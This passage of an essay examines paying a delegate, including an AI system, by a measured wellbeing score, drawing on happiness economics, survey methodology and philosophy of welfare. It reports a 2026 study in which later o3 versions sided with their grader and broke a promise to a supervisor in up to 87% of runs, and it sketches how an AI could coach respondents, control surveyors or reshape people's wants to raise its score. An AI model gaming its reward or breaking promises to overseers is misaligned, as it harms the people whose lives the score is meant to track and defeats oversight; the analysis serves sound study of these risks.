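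In *Reply to AIRisk*, his response to the chapter, Hibbard accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth, on the grounds that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human one. Hibbard (2006) added in an email that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, it would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled.

Hibbard was right that a machine capable of rearranging a galaxy would know that a molecular smiley face is not a person. But Yudkowsky answered that the machine must also classify the smiley face as something that doesn't count, and examples of ordinary human faces may not determine how it classifies things no one has ever seen. If the machine is rewarded for smiles themselves, knowing that nobody is happy gives it no reason to stop making them.

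A very small error would be enough to make mannequins yield more reward than people. Suppose the machine adds up its reward over all the faces it recognises, giving 1 for each happy human and, by mistake, one millionth for each mannequin. Eight billion happy people then add 8 billion to the reward, and a quintillion mannequins add a trillion, or 125 times as much. Averaging would remove this incentive, but Hibbard had already rejected a single average because it could reinforce killing the unhappy.

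Better recognition doesn't help with the drug, because the smiling faces belong to real people who feel good. When another critic suggested that the machine could find people's pleasure centres and keep them switched on, Hibbard (2006) replied that psychologists distinguish pleasure from *eudaimonic* happiness, which comes from living well. The critic was unconvinced. A machine can hardly tell the two apart from a smile, so its designers would need to specify what living well consists of. Hibbard had hoped the machine could learn that by watching people.

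Hibbard changed part of the design in a June 2006 message. He wrote that machines should keep learning to recognise humans and their emotions, instead of starting with a fixed recogniser, but he still wanted collective long-term human happiness as the basic reward. Continued learning would let people correct some mistakes, but it would also give a powerful machine a chance to influence the people it was learning from. In 2012 Hibbard published a note acknowledging an error in the original column and explaining that the column's main purpose had been to address the politics of safe AI.

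## The case for attaching no reward to a wellbeing figure

Some of the economists who did most to bring happiness surveys into economics think nobody should profit from raising the results. Frey and Stutzer (2008), in *Should National Happiness Be Maximized?*, admit to being euphoric about progress in measuring happiness, and they signed a call for national happiness indicators. They want governments to publish figures for regions and towns as well as the whole country, so that voters can compare their council with its neighbours. But they don't want governments to try to maximise average happiness. Stutzer (2019), in *Happiness and Public Policy*, recommends using wellbeing questions as one of several inputs to policy, not as performance indicators linked directly to decisions. Singapore could follow this advice by publishing a quality-of-life measure without tying its ministers' pay to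 it.

Even publishing a wellbeing figure attaches some reward to it. Comparing councils does little good unless a council with poor figures loses votes over them, and a council that fears losing votes has a reason to improve its figures by any available means. The critics therefore can't eliminate the gain from a good figure, only keep it small and indirect and let it compete with everything else voters care about.

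### Answering as a way of voting

Frey and Gallus predict that a government's opponents would understate their happiness and its supporters would overstate theirs. They reason that nobody can observe what a respondent really feels, so the only penalty for a false answer is a bad conscience, which they doubt would bother many people.

A respondent usually gains very little from a false answer, too. Stutzer imagines a scheme that funds regions according to their residents' reported wellbeing. Suppose a region of 500,000 people receives £1 million for every 0.1 of a point by which its average falls below the country's. If one of the 2,000 people surveyed answers 2 instead of 7, the average drops by 0.0025 and the region gains £25,000, or 5p per resident. Organised coaching is a more serious danger than individuals lying for their own gain, because a mayor who persuades everyone to answer one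 point lower brings in £10 million.

People may also lie about their wellbeing just to express a view, much as many people vote to express one. The index would then partly measure approval of the government. If half the respondents oppose the government and lower their answers by a point, while 30% support it and raise theirs by a point, the average falls by 0.2. If the two groups then swap sizes, the average rises by 0.4, even though nobody's life has changed.

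Stutzer knows of no survey method under which every respondent does best by answering truthfully. He also warns that people who feel officials are managing their moods may answer defiantly or without much thought, a response psychologists call reactance.

### The tricks open to a government

Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, sort the options of a government that fears losing office into desirable, dubious and illegitimate ones. The desirable options include reducing unemployment, improving schools and ending subsidies for commuting, because commuting makes people unhappy. The article gives much more space to the dubious options. A government can leave out prisoners, include tourists and follow up only the cheerful non-respondents. It can hold the survey on Valentine's Day and avoid asking about politics before happiness. It can delete very low scores as "outliers"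 on the grounds that nobody could have meant them. If the result is still too low, it can switch to an index based on the share of time people feel unhappy, or on blood pressure.

Frey and Gallus use "illegitimate" only for outright cheating, such as discarding unhappy answers and inventing happy ones. They class handing out a happiness pill as only dubious, because they sort methods by what democracies tolerate and not by whether people would accept the result as a benefit.

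Some of these tricks would raise the figure more than others. Suppose the average score is 7.5, one adult in 500 is in prison, and prisoners average 4. Leaving prisoners out raises the national figure by less than a hundredth of a point. If 3% of respondents give very low scores, averaging 1, deleting them as outliers raises it by 0.2. Most of the tricks also work only once. A government that has already excluded prisoners needs another trick to raise the figure next year.

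Frey and Gallus argue entirely from incentives. They do not test their prediction on a happiness index, and they acknowledge that little has been written on how far governments manipulate economic data to look good. They make a good case that a government would have a motive to manipulate the index and many ways to do it. Their conclusion that nobody can trust an index once it becomes the goal of policy is a much stronger claim, because it also depends on how often governments would cheat and by how much.

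### Having a say

Frey and Stutzer would object even to an honest government that maximised happiness, because it would reduce citizens to "metric stations" whose part in politics is to supply readings. People also want things besides happiness, such as freedom or loyalty, and may accept a less happy life to get them. A government that maximises happiness scores has already decided how much these other things matter.

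Adding up happiness scores also can't settle some questions of fairness. According to Frey and Stutzer, at least two-thirds of the benefit of a higher income wears off after about a year, as people come to expect more. If some people adjust to a lower income more easily than others, a government could minimize the loss of happiness by taxing those people and sparing the materialists, who suffer most from paying. Many would find this unfair.

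An experiment by Benjamin Olken, cited by Stutzer, suggests that people value taking part in decisions. Olken randomly assigned 49 Indonesian villages to choose development projects either through representatives or by a direct vote of all villagers. The two methods produced much the same projects, but the villagers who had voted were far more satisfied with the choice and more likely to consider it fair.

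A supporter of the wellbeing stake can welcome this result. If voting makes people more satisfied, a delegate that earns money from their satisfaction should let them vote. That seems right when the choice is between a well and a road. It is less convincing when the vote is on whether to keep the delegate, because the delegate could lose far more by being removed than it would gain from a slightly higher score.

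### What an easily faked measure is worth

Economists studying employment contracts have also found reasons to pay people a flat wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Critics expect these teachers to neglect what the tests miss, such as curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave pupils answers to the state's tests to improve her own rating. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, shows that when pay depends on something other than the employer's real objective, even the best contract generally falls short of the ideal. The size of the shortfall depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

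A model simpler than any of theirs can illustrate the problem. A delegate can raise a wellbeing figure by real improvement, a, or by manipulation, m, and receives

b(a + m)

where b is the strength of the reward. Improvement costs the delegate a²/2 and manipulation costs it cm²/2, so c is the cost of faking a rise relative to achieving one of the same size. The delegate does more of each until the next bit costs as much as it earns, which gives a = b and m = b/c. The real share of the reported rise is then

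a/(a + m) = c/(1 + c)

A stronger reward produces more improvement and more manipulation in the same proportion, so adjusting b can't change this share.

The people paying value real improvement at 1 per unit and want to limit waste. If the payment only moves money from them to the delegate, the net value of the arrangement is a − a²/2 − cm²/2. Substituting the delegate's choices gives b − b²(1 + c)/(2c), which is highest when the reward strength b equals c/(1 + c), the same as the real share.

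| Relative cost of faking, c | Best reward, b | Real improvement | Manipulation | Reported rise | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.05 |

When faking takes as much effort as improving, half the reported rise is real. When it takes a tenth as much, about 9% is. The reported rise is the same in every row, so people who look only at the figure can't tell which row applies. If they mistakenly set b at 1 when c is 0.1, the delegate produces one unit of real improvement and ten of manipulation. The improvement takes 0.5 units of effort and the manipulation takes 5, so subtracting the total effort from the one unit gained leaves a net loss of 4.5.

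In the model, high capability alone does not justify giving a delegate almost no reward. If the delegate becomes ten times better at both improving wellbeing and manipulating the figure, the real share and the best reward stay the same. They fall only if its ability to manipulate grows faster than its ability to improve wellbeing. This seems likely for an AI system, because it could talk to every respondent at almost no cost, while a new hospital would still need land, concrete and nurses.

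In the model so far, manipulation wastes effort but hurts no one, so the best reward is small but never zero. Suppose each unit of manipulation also does harm h, for instance because miserable people who report that they are fine no longer get help. The best reward is then (c − h)/(1 + c), which reaches zero when h equals c. If c is 0.1, the best policy is to pay nothing once a unit of manipulation does a tenth as much harm as a unit of real improvement does good.

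Holmstrom and Milgrom give a different reason for setting the bonus at zero. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but not whether he takes care. If the builder can shift his attention freely between the two, any bonus for finishing on time makes him stop taking care. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care is worth nothing, so the homeowner does best to pay a fixed sum. The result also requires a builder who doesn't mind working up to a point, and who will divide his time as the homeowner asks when no bonus favours either task. Many civil servants fit this description, but a ruler who helps people only when he is rewarded for it does not. In the illustrative model, a reward of zero therefore produces no improvement.

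The rule that a more distorted measure calls for a weaker reward has exceptions. In *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) find that more distortion can call for a stronger reward once they account for career ambitions and the ratchet effect, in which good results this year bring a harder target next year.

### AI models that side with their grader

The delegate in the model wants the payment from the start. An AI system trained on a score might instead learn to pursue what its developers meant the score to measure. Developers usually can't tell from behaviour alone whether a system pursues the score or that intended goal, because both kinds of system act alike as long as the *grader*, the automated process that scores the system's output, rewards what the developers want.

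In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model sides with its grader or its users by changing what it believes about them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If a model sides with its grader, its two copies will write in different styles, each matching the style its documents say the grader rewards.

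The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against a fictional European law. Later versions followed the grader more than earlier ones did, on average across 14 coding tests, whether it was set against the users, the leadership or the law. The results changed comparatively little between versions when the documents set those three against each other, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority they read about.

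Another test concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
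|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that honesty would be rewarded. This suggests that a grader that rewarded exactly the right things would get very good behaviour. But a wellbeing survey records only people's answers, so a reward based on it can't favour improving their lives over coaching them to report higher wellbeing.

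Training that rewards cheating seems to strengthen the tendency to favour what the grader prefers. Højmark and colleagues applied their method to two models that had learned to tamper with tests while Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for the first model, compared with 33 for its original version. For the second model, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for its original version.

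The evidence on how the tendency grows comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. Both sets made the early version break its promise far less often, probably because the documents discussed honesty so much. Nobody rewarded these models for human wellbeing or gave them a population to influence. Still, the experiment supports one assumption of the illustrative model, that a delegate may pursue the score even when it knows that the people in charge want something else.

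For an AI, attaching no reward to a wellbeing figure would mean keeping the figure out of training and using it only to check the finished system. Developers would also have to resist retraining the system each time it fails the check and releasing the first version that passes, because that would still select for the score.

### Whether an independent office would help

Governments have a motive to falsify every official statistic, and many countries rely on independent offices to stop them. Frey and Gallus would likewise make the body that compiles a happiness index independent of government, like the central banks of Germany and Switzerland. But Frey (2012), in *Happiness And Public Policies*, calls it an "illusion" that any public institution could be completely isolated from political power. He thinks even formally independent central banks tended to follow their governments' wishes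 in the financial crisis. Academics could expose a false index, but might keep quiet for fear of losing research money.

The cases he cites support both sides. Argentina reported inflation of 9.7% when the real rate was about 24%, and Greece understated its budget deficits, but outsiders found out because prices and debts leave traces that other people can check.

Frey and Gallus argue that manipulating happiness data leaves no trace, because nobody can compare an answer with an observable truth. That is right for a single answer, but an average can be checked against another survey. A university can put the same question to its own sample of 2,000 people. If each survey has a standard error of just under 0.05, the difference between them has a standard error of about 0.06, so an official average that was 0.2 too high would stand out. A second survey could reveal invented answers and deleted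 outliers, but it could reveal that prisoners had been left out only if it had access to the prisons. It would not reveal that propaganda or fear had taught people to answer 8, because they would give the university the same answer.

Frey prefers many competing indices, from trade unions and environmental groups as well as the government, with citizens deciding which to believe. This suits a published figure better than one tied to pay, because a contract has to name its measure in advance. A contract could name several indices and pay according to the lowest, so that the delegate had to raise them all, but coaching would still raise them all.

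In the model, independent offices and rival surveys make manipulation harder. If they raise c from 0.1 to 1, the best reward rises from 0.09 to 0.5 and the arrangement becomes about five times as valuable. This is a good reason to attach some reward to wellbeing in a country where the government can't dismiss the statisticians or silence the universities. In a dictatorship, Frey expects manipulation to make the index close to useless, and an AI system that ran the statistical office and the press would have at least as much control over the index as a dictator does.

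## Whether answers can rise while lives do not

A rise in wellbeing is easy to fake if people's answers can shift easily while their lives and wants stay the same. The questionnaire may change, people may become afraid to give a low score, officials may coach them, or the numbers on the scale may come to mean something different to them. Each of these alters h, the part of the formula that turns what a person feels into what she reports.

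### The question before the question

The clearest measurement of how much a questionnaire can affect people's answers came about by accident. From January 2008, the polling company Gallup telephoned 1,000 randomly chosen American adults a day. It asked them to imagine a ladder running from the worst possible life for them, on rung 0, to the best, on rung 10, and to say where they stood. In *The financial crisis and the well-being of Americans*, Deaton (2012) used three years of these interviews to track Americans' answers through the crash. He found that the largest change was a jump on 6 April 2009, when nothing much had happened. Judging by the differences between rich and poor countries, income per head would have had to more than double to produce a jump that large.

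The cause was the questionnaire, in which Gallup had put its political questions immediately before the ladder because 2008 was an election year. Gallup noticed that scores moved whenever the political questions changed, so from 6 January 2009 it stopped asking a random half of respondents those questions before the ladder. Those who still answered the political questions first placed themselves about 0.6 of a rung lower than the others. Deaton calculates that three-quarters of the population would have to lose their jobs to lower the average by as much.

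On 6 April Gallup added what it calls a "re-orienting" question in between, about people's satisfaction with their personal lives, and the gap fell below 0.1. The political questions still affected answers about 16 questions after the ladder, where they made people 3.6 percentage points less likely to be satisfied with their standard of living. In the raw figures Americans had more than recovered from the crash by the spring of 2009, but after Deaton's corrections they were still below their January 2008 level at the end of 2010.

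Nobody at Gallup gained from this, but a delegate paid by measured wellbeing could. It could ask about politics before the wellbeing question in the first year, drop the politics questions in the second, and be credited with a gain of 0.6 of a point for every adult. The British Treasury values a point at £13,000, so this would count as a benefit of £7,800 per adult. Anyone who compared the two questionnaires could see the change. A contract could fix the wording and order of the questions, and require a split sample like Gallup's before any change.

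The choice of wellbeing question matters even before there is a contract. In *The Cantril Ladder elicits thoughts about power and wealth*, Nilsson, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2024) analysed the words that 1,581 British adults associated with the ladder question. They found that the question brought power and wealth to mind, so a delegate that expected to make people richer and neglect everything else would have reason to ask to be paid by ladder scores.

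### What frightened people say

Fear is harder to measure, because someone who is afraid to give a low score is also afraid to admit it. Researchers address this with a *list experiment*, which lets people reveal a view without anyone learning who holds it.

Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, ran a list experiment in April 2022 with 3,000 Russians from an online work platform. Half of them, chosen at random, saw a list of three things: monthly payments to poor families, same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion. The other half saw the same list plus the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine. Everyone reported only how many of the things they supported. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who support the war, which was 53%. When the researchers asked the people with the shorter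 list directly, 68% said they supported the war.

Cautious people accounted for most of the gap. Among the half of respondents more willing to take risks, the two methods gave similar results. Among the others, support was 66% by the direct question and 46% by the list. Fear may not explain the whole gap. In a further experiment, 87% of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war, but the list put their support at about the same level as everyone else's. Chapkovski and Schaub think some of them were going along with what they took to be the majority view. With different data, the two researchers later put the overall gap at about 10 points.

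The method itself can produce some of a gap like this. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used lists of politicians to measure Vladimir Putin's support in 2015 and found it largely genuine. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) reports what happened when they repeated the work in 2020 and 2021, with about 1,600 Russians in each survey. The lists put his support 9 to 23 points lower than the direct question did. People might have become more afraid, but to check whether the method contributed, the researchers had also run lists for figures whom Russians have little reason to lie about, such as Fidel Castro and the former Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

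| Person and date | Support, direct question | Support, by list | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |

Apparently people undercount when a list is longer, whoever is on it. Subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's leaves 7 points, which is well within the margin of error. With a different kind of list, the gaps were 31 points for Castro and 29 for Putin, so there was no sign of fear. Frye and colleagues cautiously conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

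Undercounting explains the wartime result less convincingly, because it is hard to see why only cautious people would miscount. Some Russians probably hide their opinions, but fewer than the raw gaps suggest.

Estimates for China disagree even more. *Making the List* describes an experiment by Tang, part of a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13, in which the list showed only 4 percentage points more distrust than the direct question. In online experiments in 2020, about 94% of respondents said directly that they supported Xi Jinping, but the lists put the figure between 65% and 70%. Undercounting could also explain part of that gap.

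All these experiments concern political support, and a question about one's own life is normally much safer to answer honestly. It would become less safe if every low answer cost the ruler money. If one person in ten then said 7 instead of an honest 4, the average would rise by 0.3.

### Coaching for a bonus

Someone whose pay depends on the answers can coach people to give higher ones, even if nobody fears him. When a manufacturer's customer survey affects their bonuses, American car salespeople often tell buyers that anything below top marks counts as a failure. A buyer who thought the service deserved an 8 has little reason to refuse a pleasant person a 10, so the score can rise without any improvement in the service.

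Officials can coach respondents too. In China, where higher authorities judge local governments partly by telephone surveys of residents, some local governments have messaged people before the calls, asking them to say they are satisfied. We can't tell from either example how much coaching changes an average, because nobody records what the same people would have said without it.

A delegate that knows who is in the sample can raise the average by coaching far fewer people. Suppose a survey interviews 2,000 adults in a country of 50 million adults, and the delegate wants to raise the average by 0.2. It has to persuade one adult in twenty to answer four points higher. That means 100 people if it has the list of names, and 2.5 million if it doesn't know whom the surveyors will call.

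A campaign to get millions of people to give higher answers is expensive for human officials and leaves many witnesses. An AI system that already talked to most of the population could word the request differently for each person, or merely remind people of something pleasant on the morning of the interview. There would then be no common script to leak.

### When a 7 stops meaning 7

People can also start to rate their lives more strictly or more generously without anyone asking them to. In *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data*, Fabian (2021) compares this to two teachers who agree on an essay's quality but give it different grades. He calls the change *scale norming*, and others call it *rescaling*.

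His example is a group of Tongans who moved to New Zealand after winning a visa lottery. Their incomes rose, but on a ten-step ladder from poor to rich they placed themselves no higher than the applicants who had lost the lottery and stayed at home. Yet they placed themselves 0.75 of a step higher than where they said they had stood in Tonga. They seem to have known they were better off, but they were now using a ladder with richer people at the top.

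Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, express the idea as a formula:

reported score = (satisfaction − k) ÷ d

Here satisfaction is measured in the steps people used at the start, when k is 0 and d is 1. If the best life people can imagine improves and stretches the scale by a tenth, d becomes 1.1, and a person whose satisfaction is 8 reports 7.3. If both ends of the scale instead move up by two steps, k becomes 2, and the same person reports 6.

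To estimate the change, Prati and Senik use surveys that asked people how satisfied they were now and how satisfied they had been some years before. People give both answers on their current scale, so comparing the remembered score with the one given at the time should show whether the scale has moved. Americans gave an average of 6.58 on the ladder in 1959, but in 1964 they rated their lives of five years earlier at 5.92. People tend to remember the past as slightly worse than they rated it at the time, and a separate survey of 1,647 Americans, interviewed twice in two weeks, put this error at 0.12. Correcting for it raises the remembered score to 6.04, which leaves a gap of 0.54 to attribute to the change in scale. If the whole scale had moved up by that much, the 1964 average of 6.81 would equal 7.35 on the 1959 scale, and the rise since 1959 would be 0.77 instead of the reported 0.23.

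Prati and Senik repeat this step for each five-year period up to 2008. Reported satisfaction shows no clear trend within any of the three survey series they join, but corrected satisfaction roughly doubles. If they assume instead that the bottom of the scale stayed fixed and the top stretched, corrected satisfaction reaches 17.2 on what was a ten-step scale.

These long-run figures are uncertain because small errors accumulate over nine steps. The correction would disappear if people remembered life five years ago as about 0.7 of a point worse than they had rated it at the time, rather than 0.12 worse. Prati and Senik try errors of up to 0.6 and still find a clear rise, and a test in which 557 people recalled their incomes suggests that the average error doesn't grow between one year and two years back. But they cite a South African sample in which the error was 0.44 after two weeks. The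 corrected scores do follow events better than the ordinary ones. Among 990 British residents, events such as a new job or the end of a debt explained about 3% of the variation in how ordinary scores changed over a year, and 10 or 11% of the variation in how corrected scores changed.

Rescaling can also hide a large fall in satisfaction. Ukrainians reported the same average satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But when asked in 2023 to rate their lives five years earlier, they gave much higher ratings than people had given at the time. Prati and Senik estimate that true satisfaction had fallen by nearly two steps, and that the best life people could imagine had also become worse. They find a smaller fall in true satisfaction in Germany and France in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, although reported scores had risen.

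So a delegate paid by the ordinary score might raise living standards for fifty years and earn almost nothing, or let its country fall into ruin and lose almost nothing. Both effects weaken the link between the delegate's reward and people's lives. The second could also be used to cheat. If a government keeps out foreign news so that people no longer know how well others live, the top of their scale may come down. With d at 0.8, a satisfaction of 5 is then reported as 6.25.

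All this assumes that people have changed how they report their lives. They may instead want more as they get more, in which case they are no more satisfied and the flat American scores are accurate. Prati and Senik acknowledge that both explanations fit the same data and that no study has definitively separated them. Even accurate reports would not settle whether people whose wants have changed are better off.

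Fabian tried to at least rule out bad memory. He asked 278 students and 1,050 other Australians to draw a line showing their satisfaction over the past ten years, and also to score their lives now and ten years ago. A faulty memory should distort the line and the scores alike. Yet 13.6% of people drew lines that didn't match their scores, including one whose line rose by 4.5 points while the scores fell by 4. He admits this doesn't prove scale norming, because some respondents may have been careless and others may have used very wide steps.

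Paying the delegate by the corrected score instead would reward it for running down its own record, or its predecessor's, because that score rises when people remember the past as worse. Fabian describes an experiment in which students took a course that did nothing for their study skills. They convinced themselves that they had improved by remembering their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. A delegate that announced a major improvement programme every year might produce the same effect across a whole country and be paid for it each time.

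### What the safeguards catch

Independent surveyors can keep the questionnaire fixed and the sample secret, which prevents tampering and makes coaching much harder. They can do little about fear unless people also trust them to keep answers anonymous. Anonymity also helps somewhat against coaching, because an official who can't check people's answers can't reward or punish them for what they say, though some may still give the answers he wants as a favour. Neither independence nor anonymity affects rescaling, because people who rescale are already answering honestly.

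To check for rescaling, researchers use *anchoring vignettes*, short descriptions of invented people whose lives respondents rate along with their own. Suppose Anna has a steady job, two friends and a bad back, and people give her life a 6 one year and a 7 a few years later. Anna hasn't changed, so people have become more generous, which probably accounts for about a point of any rise in their own scores. Fabian cites a study of ten European countries in which this kind of adjustment moved Denmark from first place in life satisfaction to fifth. Cooper, Heffetz and colleagues point out that most wellbeing research assumes everyone uses the scale in the same way.

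Vignettes don't detect lies told out of fear, because a frightened person can rate Anna honestly and lie only about herself. Vignette ratings can also be coached. If the payers subtract a point whenever people rate Anna more generously, the delegate can avoid the deduction by teaching people to rate her harshly.

A list experiment with a statement such as "I am satisfied with my life" can detect fear, if the researchers also test harmless items, such as support for Castro, to measure undercounting. But even with 1,600 people, the margin of error in the Russian experiments was usually 8 to 10 percentage points, so a payer would notice widespread fear but miss a modest amount.

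Behaviour provides a check that doesn't depend on what people say. Kaiser and Oswald found that people who report low scores are more likely to leave their jobs and partners. If people who report 6 start leaving as often as people who used to report 4, then a 6 probably now means what a 4 used to, though leaving may also have become easier. Emigration is ambiguous in the same way, since some people leave a poor country only once they can afford the journey. But the countries they go to can count them, so the delegate would find it hard to falsify the figure.

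Frey and Gallus mention that satisfied people commit fewer suicides, so a score that rises along with the suicide rate should cause suspicion. But suicide is too rare to reveal small distortions in the score. A country of 5 million people with a yearly rate of 10 suicides per 100,000 would average 500 a year, and chance could easily move that by 45 in either direction. The delegate may also employ the people who record the cause of death.

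| Cause of the higher score | What is most likely to catch it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Changed questionnaire | Independent surveyors, split samples | A favourable question chosen at the outset |
| Fear | Anonymity that people believe in, list experiments | Modest or very deep fear |
| Coaching | A secret sample, witnesses | Tailored persuasion, favours |
| Rescaling | Vignettes, rates of leaving at each score | Coached vignettes |

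Most of these safeguards fail if the delegate controls the surveyors. It can then choose the questions, learn who is in the sample and read the answers. Once people suspect this, they stop trusting promises of anonymity. Outsiders can still count emigrants as long as the delegate leaves the border open.

A delegate that leaves the surveyors alone but controls what people read and hear is in some ways harder to catch. Vignettes would still reveal part of what it does, because people who have lost sight of better lives should give Anna a higher mark too. But vignettes would miss people's mistakes about their own situation. Someone who doesn't know that the water is slowly making her ill can truthfully say she is satisfied, and she has no reason to leave, so the harm would go unnoticed unless somebody tested the water.

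## Whether changing what people want makes them better off

Someone who knows that her water is making her ill can still truthfully say she is satisfied, if she has stopped expecting to be well. Her score is higher because she wants less than she used to. Nobody has coached or frightened her, and she isn't rescaling, because each number means the same to her as before. Philosophers disagree about whether she is now better off, and whether a delegate deserves payment for bringing this about depends on the answer.

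### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster coined the term "adaptive preferences". His chapter *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016; first published in 1983) starts from La Fontaine's fable of a starving fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and declares them too green to eat. A utilitarian who judges policies by how far they satisfy people's wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox. But the fox thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion hardly justifies keeping them from him. The problem is worse with a powerful delegate, which may be able to put the grapes out of reach itself and then use the fox's lack of interest to justify doing so.

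*The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on Elster's account, the fox who can't reach the grapes doesn't notice himself changing. Wanting what he can't get is painful, and he feels relief when he stops wanting it. Elster objects to this process, whether or not the grapes would be good for the fox.

The Indian economist Amartya Sen and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with what deprived people lack. They judge a life by what the person is able to do and be, and *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (Nussbaum 2001) discusses the case of women. A woman whose parents kept her out of school may not miss it, and a government guided by her satisfaction score would spend the money elsewhere. Sen and Nussbaum can call this a loss even if she gave up on school calmly and deliberately. The drawback is that someone else has to decide what she should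 have had, and it would be worrying to leave that decision to a powerful delegate.

La Fontaine sided with the fox, ending his fable by asking whether calling the grapes sour wasn't better than complaining. Hugh Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few commentators dismiss adaptive preferences altogether, and his title recalls the ancient schools that taught people to want less. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) goes further and argues that many supposed cases of sour grapes are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal of the preference separates the good cases from the bad. A runner who loses a leg and takes up the cello may be very glad of her new ambition, and it would be odd to discount her happiness.

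No one wants to ban every influence on what people want. Such a ban would require a ruler or an AI to close schools and therapy clinics. Schools teach children to enjoy books they would never have asked for. Therapy for depression, the cheapest way to reduce misery in Layard's estimates, works partly by changing what patients expect of themselves and other people.

These are good reasons to count contentment as a benefit, but weaker ones for paying a delegate to produce it. The woman with the bad water is content, but she is still ill, and her children drink the same water. If lowering her hopes costs less than digging a new well, a delegate paid by her score will lower her hopes, and once she stops complaining, it has little reason to dig. One can value her contentment and still object that she got it instead of clean water.

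### A drug that satisfies the desire it creates

A delegate could also give people new wants that it can easily satisfy. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The injection is neither pleasant nor painful, but the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. You have ample supplies, so you never feel this pain, and the rest of your life goes on as before.

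Parfit uses the case against *summative* theories of wellbeing, which add up a person's satisfied desires, weighted by strength, and subtract the unsatisfied ones. Suppose your wish to be free of the drug has a strength of 2, and each morning's desire for it has a strength of 10. By this count you gain 8 a day, so the person who made you an addict has improved your life, and a second drug would improve it again. Parfit finds this implausible. He prefers *global* theories, which count only what people want for their lives as a whole, or for some part of their lives considered as a whole. On these theories, satisfying the cravings adds nothing to your wellbeing, because you would rather not be an addict.

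Parfit's distinction matters when choosing which measure of wellbeing to reward. When users give a thumbs-up to each answer from an AI system, they record whether it satisfied one small desire after another, so the system can gain by creating requests and then granting them. A life satisfaction question comes closer to measuring a global preference. An addict who regrets her addiction may well give a lower score, so a delegate rewarded for life satisfaction would gain nothing from Parfit's drug unless it could also remove the regret.

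The American philosopher Chris Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the drug in Parfit's example does any harm. He argues that if you strongly want the injection and know that you are getting it, you will surely enjoy it, so the case resembles a friend introducing you to morning coffee. This is a fair reply to Parfit, whose example guarantees ample supplies, but a ruler need not guarantee them. Unlike a coffee drinker, who can go to another shop, a population that depends on its ruler for tomorrow's injection will find it hard to refuse him anything.

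Heathwood then describes a harder case, in which nobody has regrets. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. The offer includes a pill that would gradually make you want all of them and stop missing your old life. You would satisfy far more of your desires than if you stayed. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for you, although he would decline it himself and doesn't think declining is irrational.

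He reaches this conclusion because he judges each life by the desires a person would have while living it. Judging by present desires instead seems wrong, because it implies that someone who doesn't care to try an unfamiliar dish would be better off with her usual dull meal, even if she would have loved the new one. But on Heathwood's view, a delegate that secretly gave everyone the pill would have improved their lives, whatever else was wrong with its conduct. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a similar pill for a man who already has a happy life, full of people he loves. The pill would still raise his wellbeing, so a delegate could profit by replacing attachments he doesn't want to lose.

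The philosopher L. W. Sumner (1996) tries to keep people's own judgement at the centre of wellbeing without accepting results like these. He holds that a person's contentment shows her life is going well only if that contentment is informed and autonomous. In his essay *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, he imagines you discovering that you were deceived about something important to you, such as your achievements or other people's feelings about you. You would probably be hurt and angry, which suggests that you cared about how things really were. Sumner doesn't claim that people always prefer the truth, and he thinks it puritanical to say that an evening of illusion must be worse for them than reality.

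The woman with the bad water meets the first condition, since she knows the water is bad. If years of propaganda taught her to expect nothing better, she fails the second. But everyone's wants come partly from parents, schools and advertisers, so autonomy is a matter of degree. To apply the second condition, the people paying the delegate would have to find out how each person came to want what she wants, and a life satisfaction survey doesn't measure that.

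### Bob and the conspiracy theories

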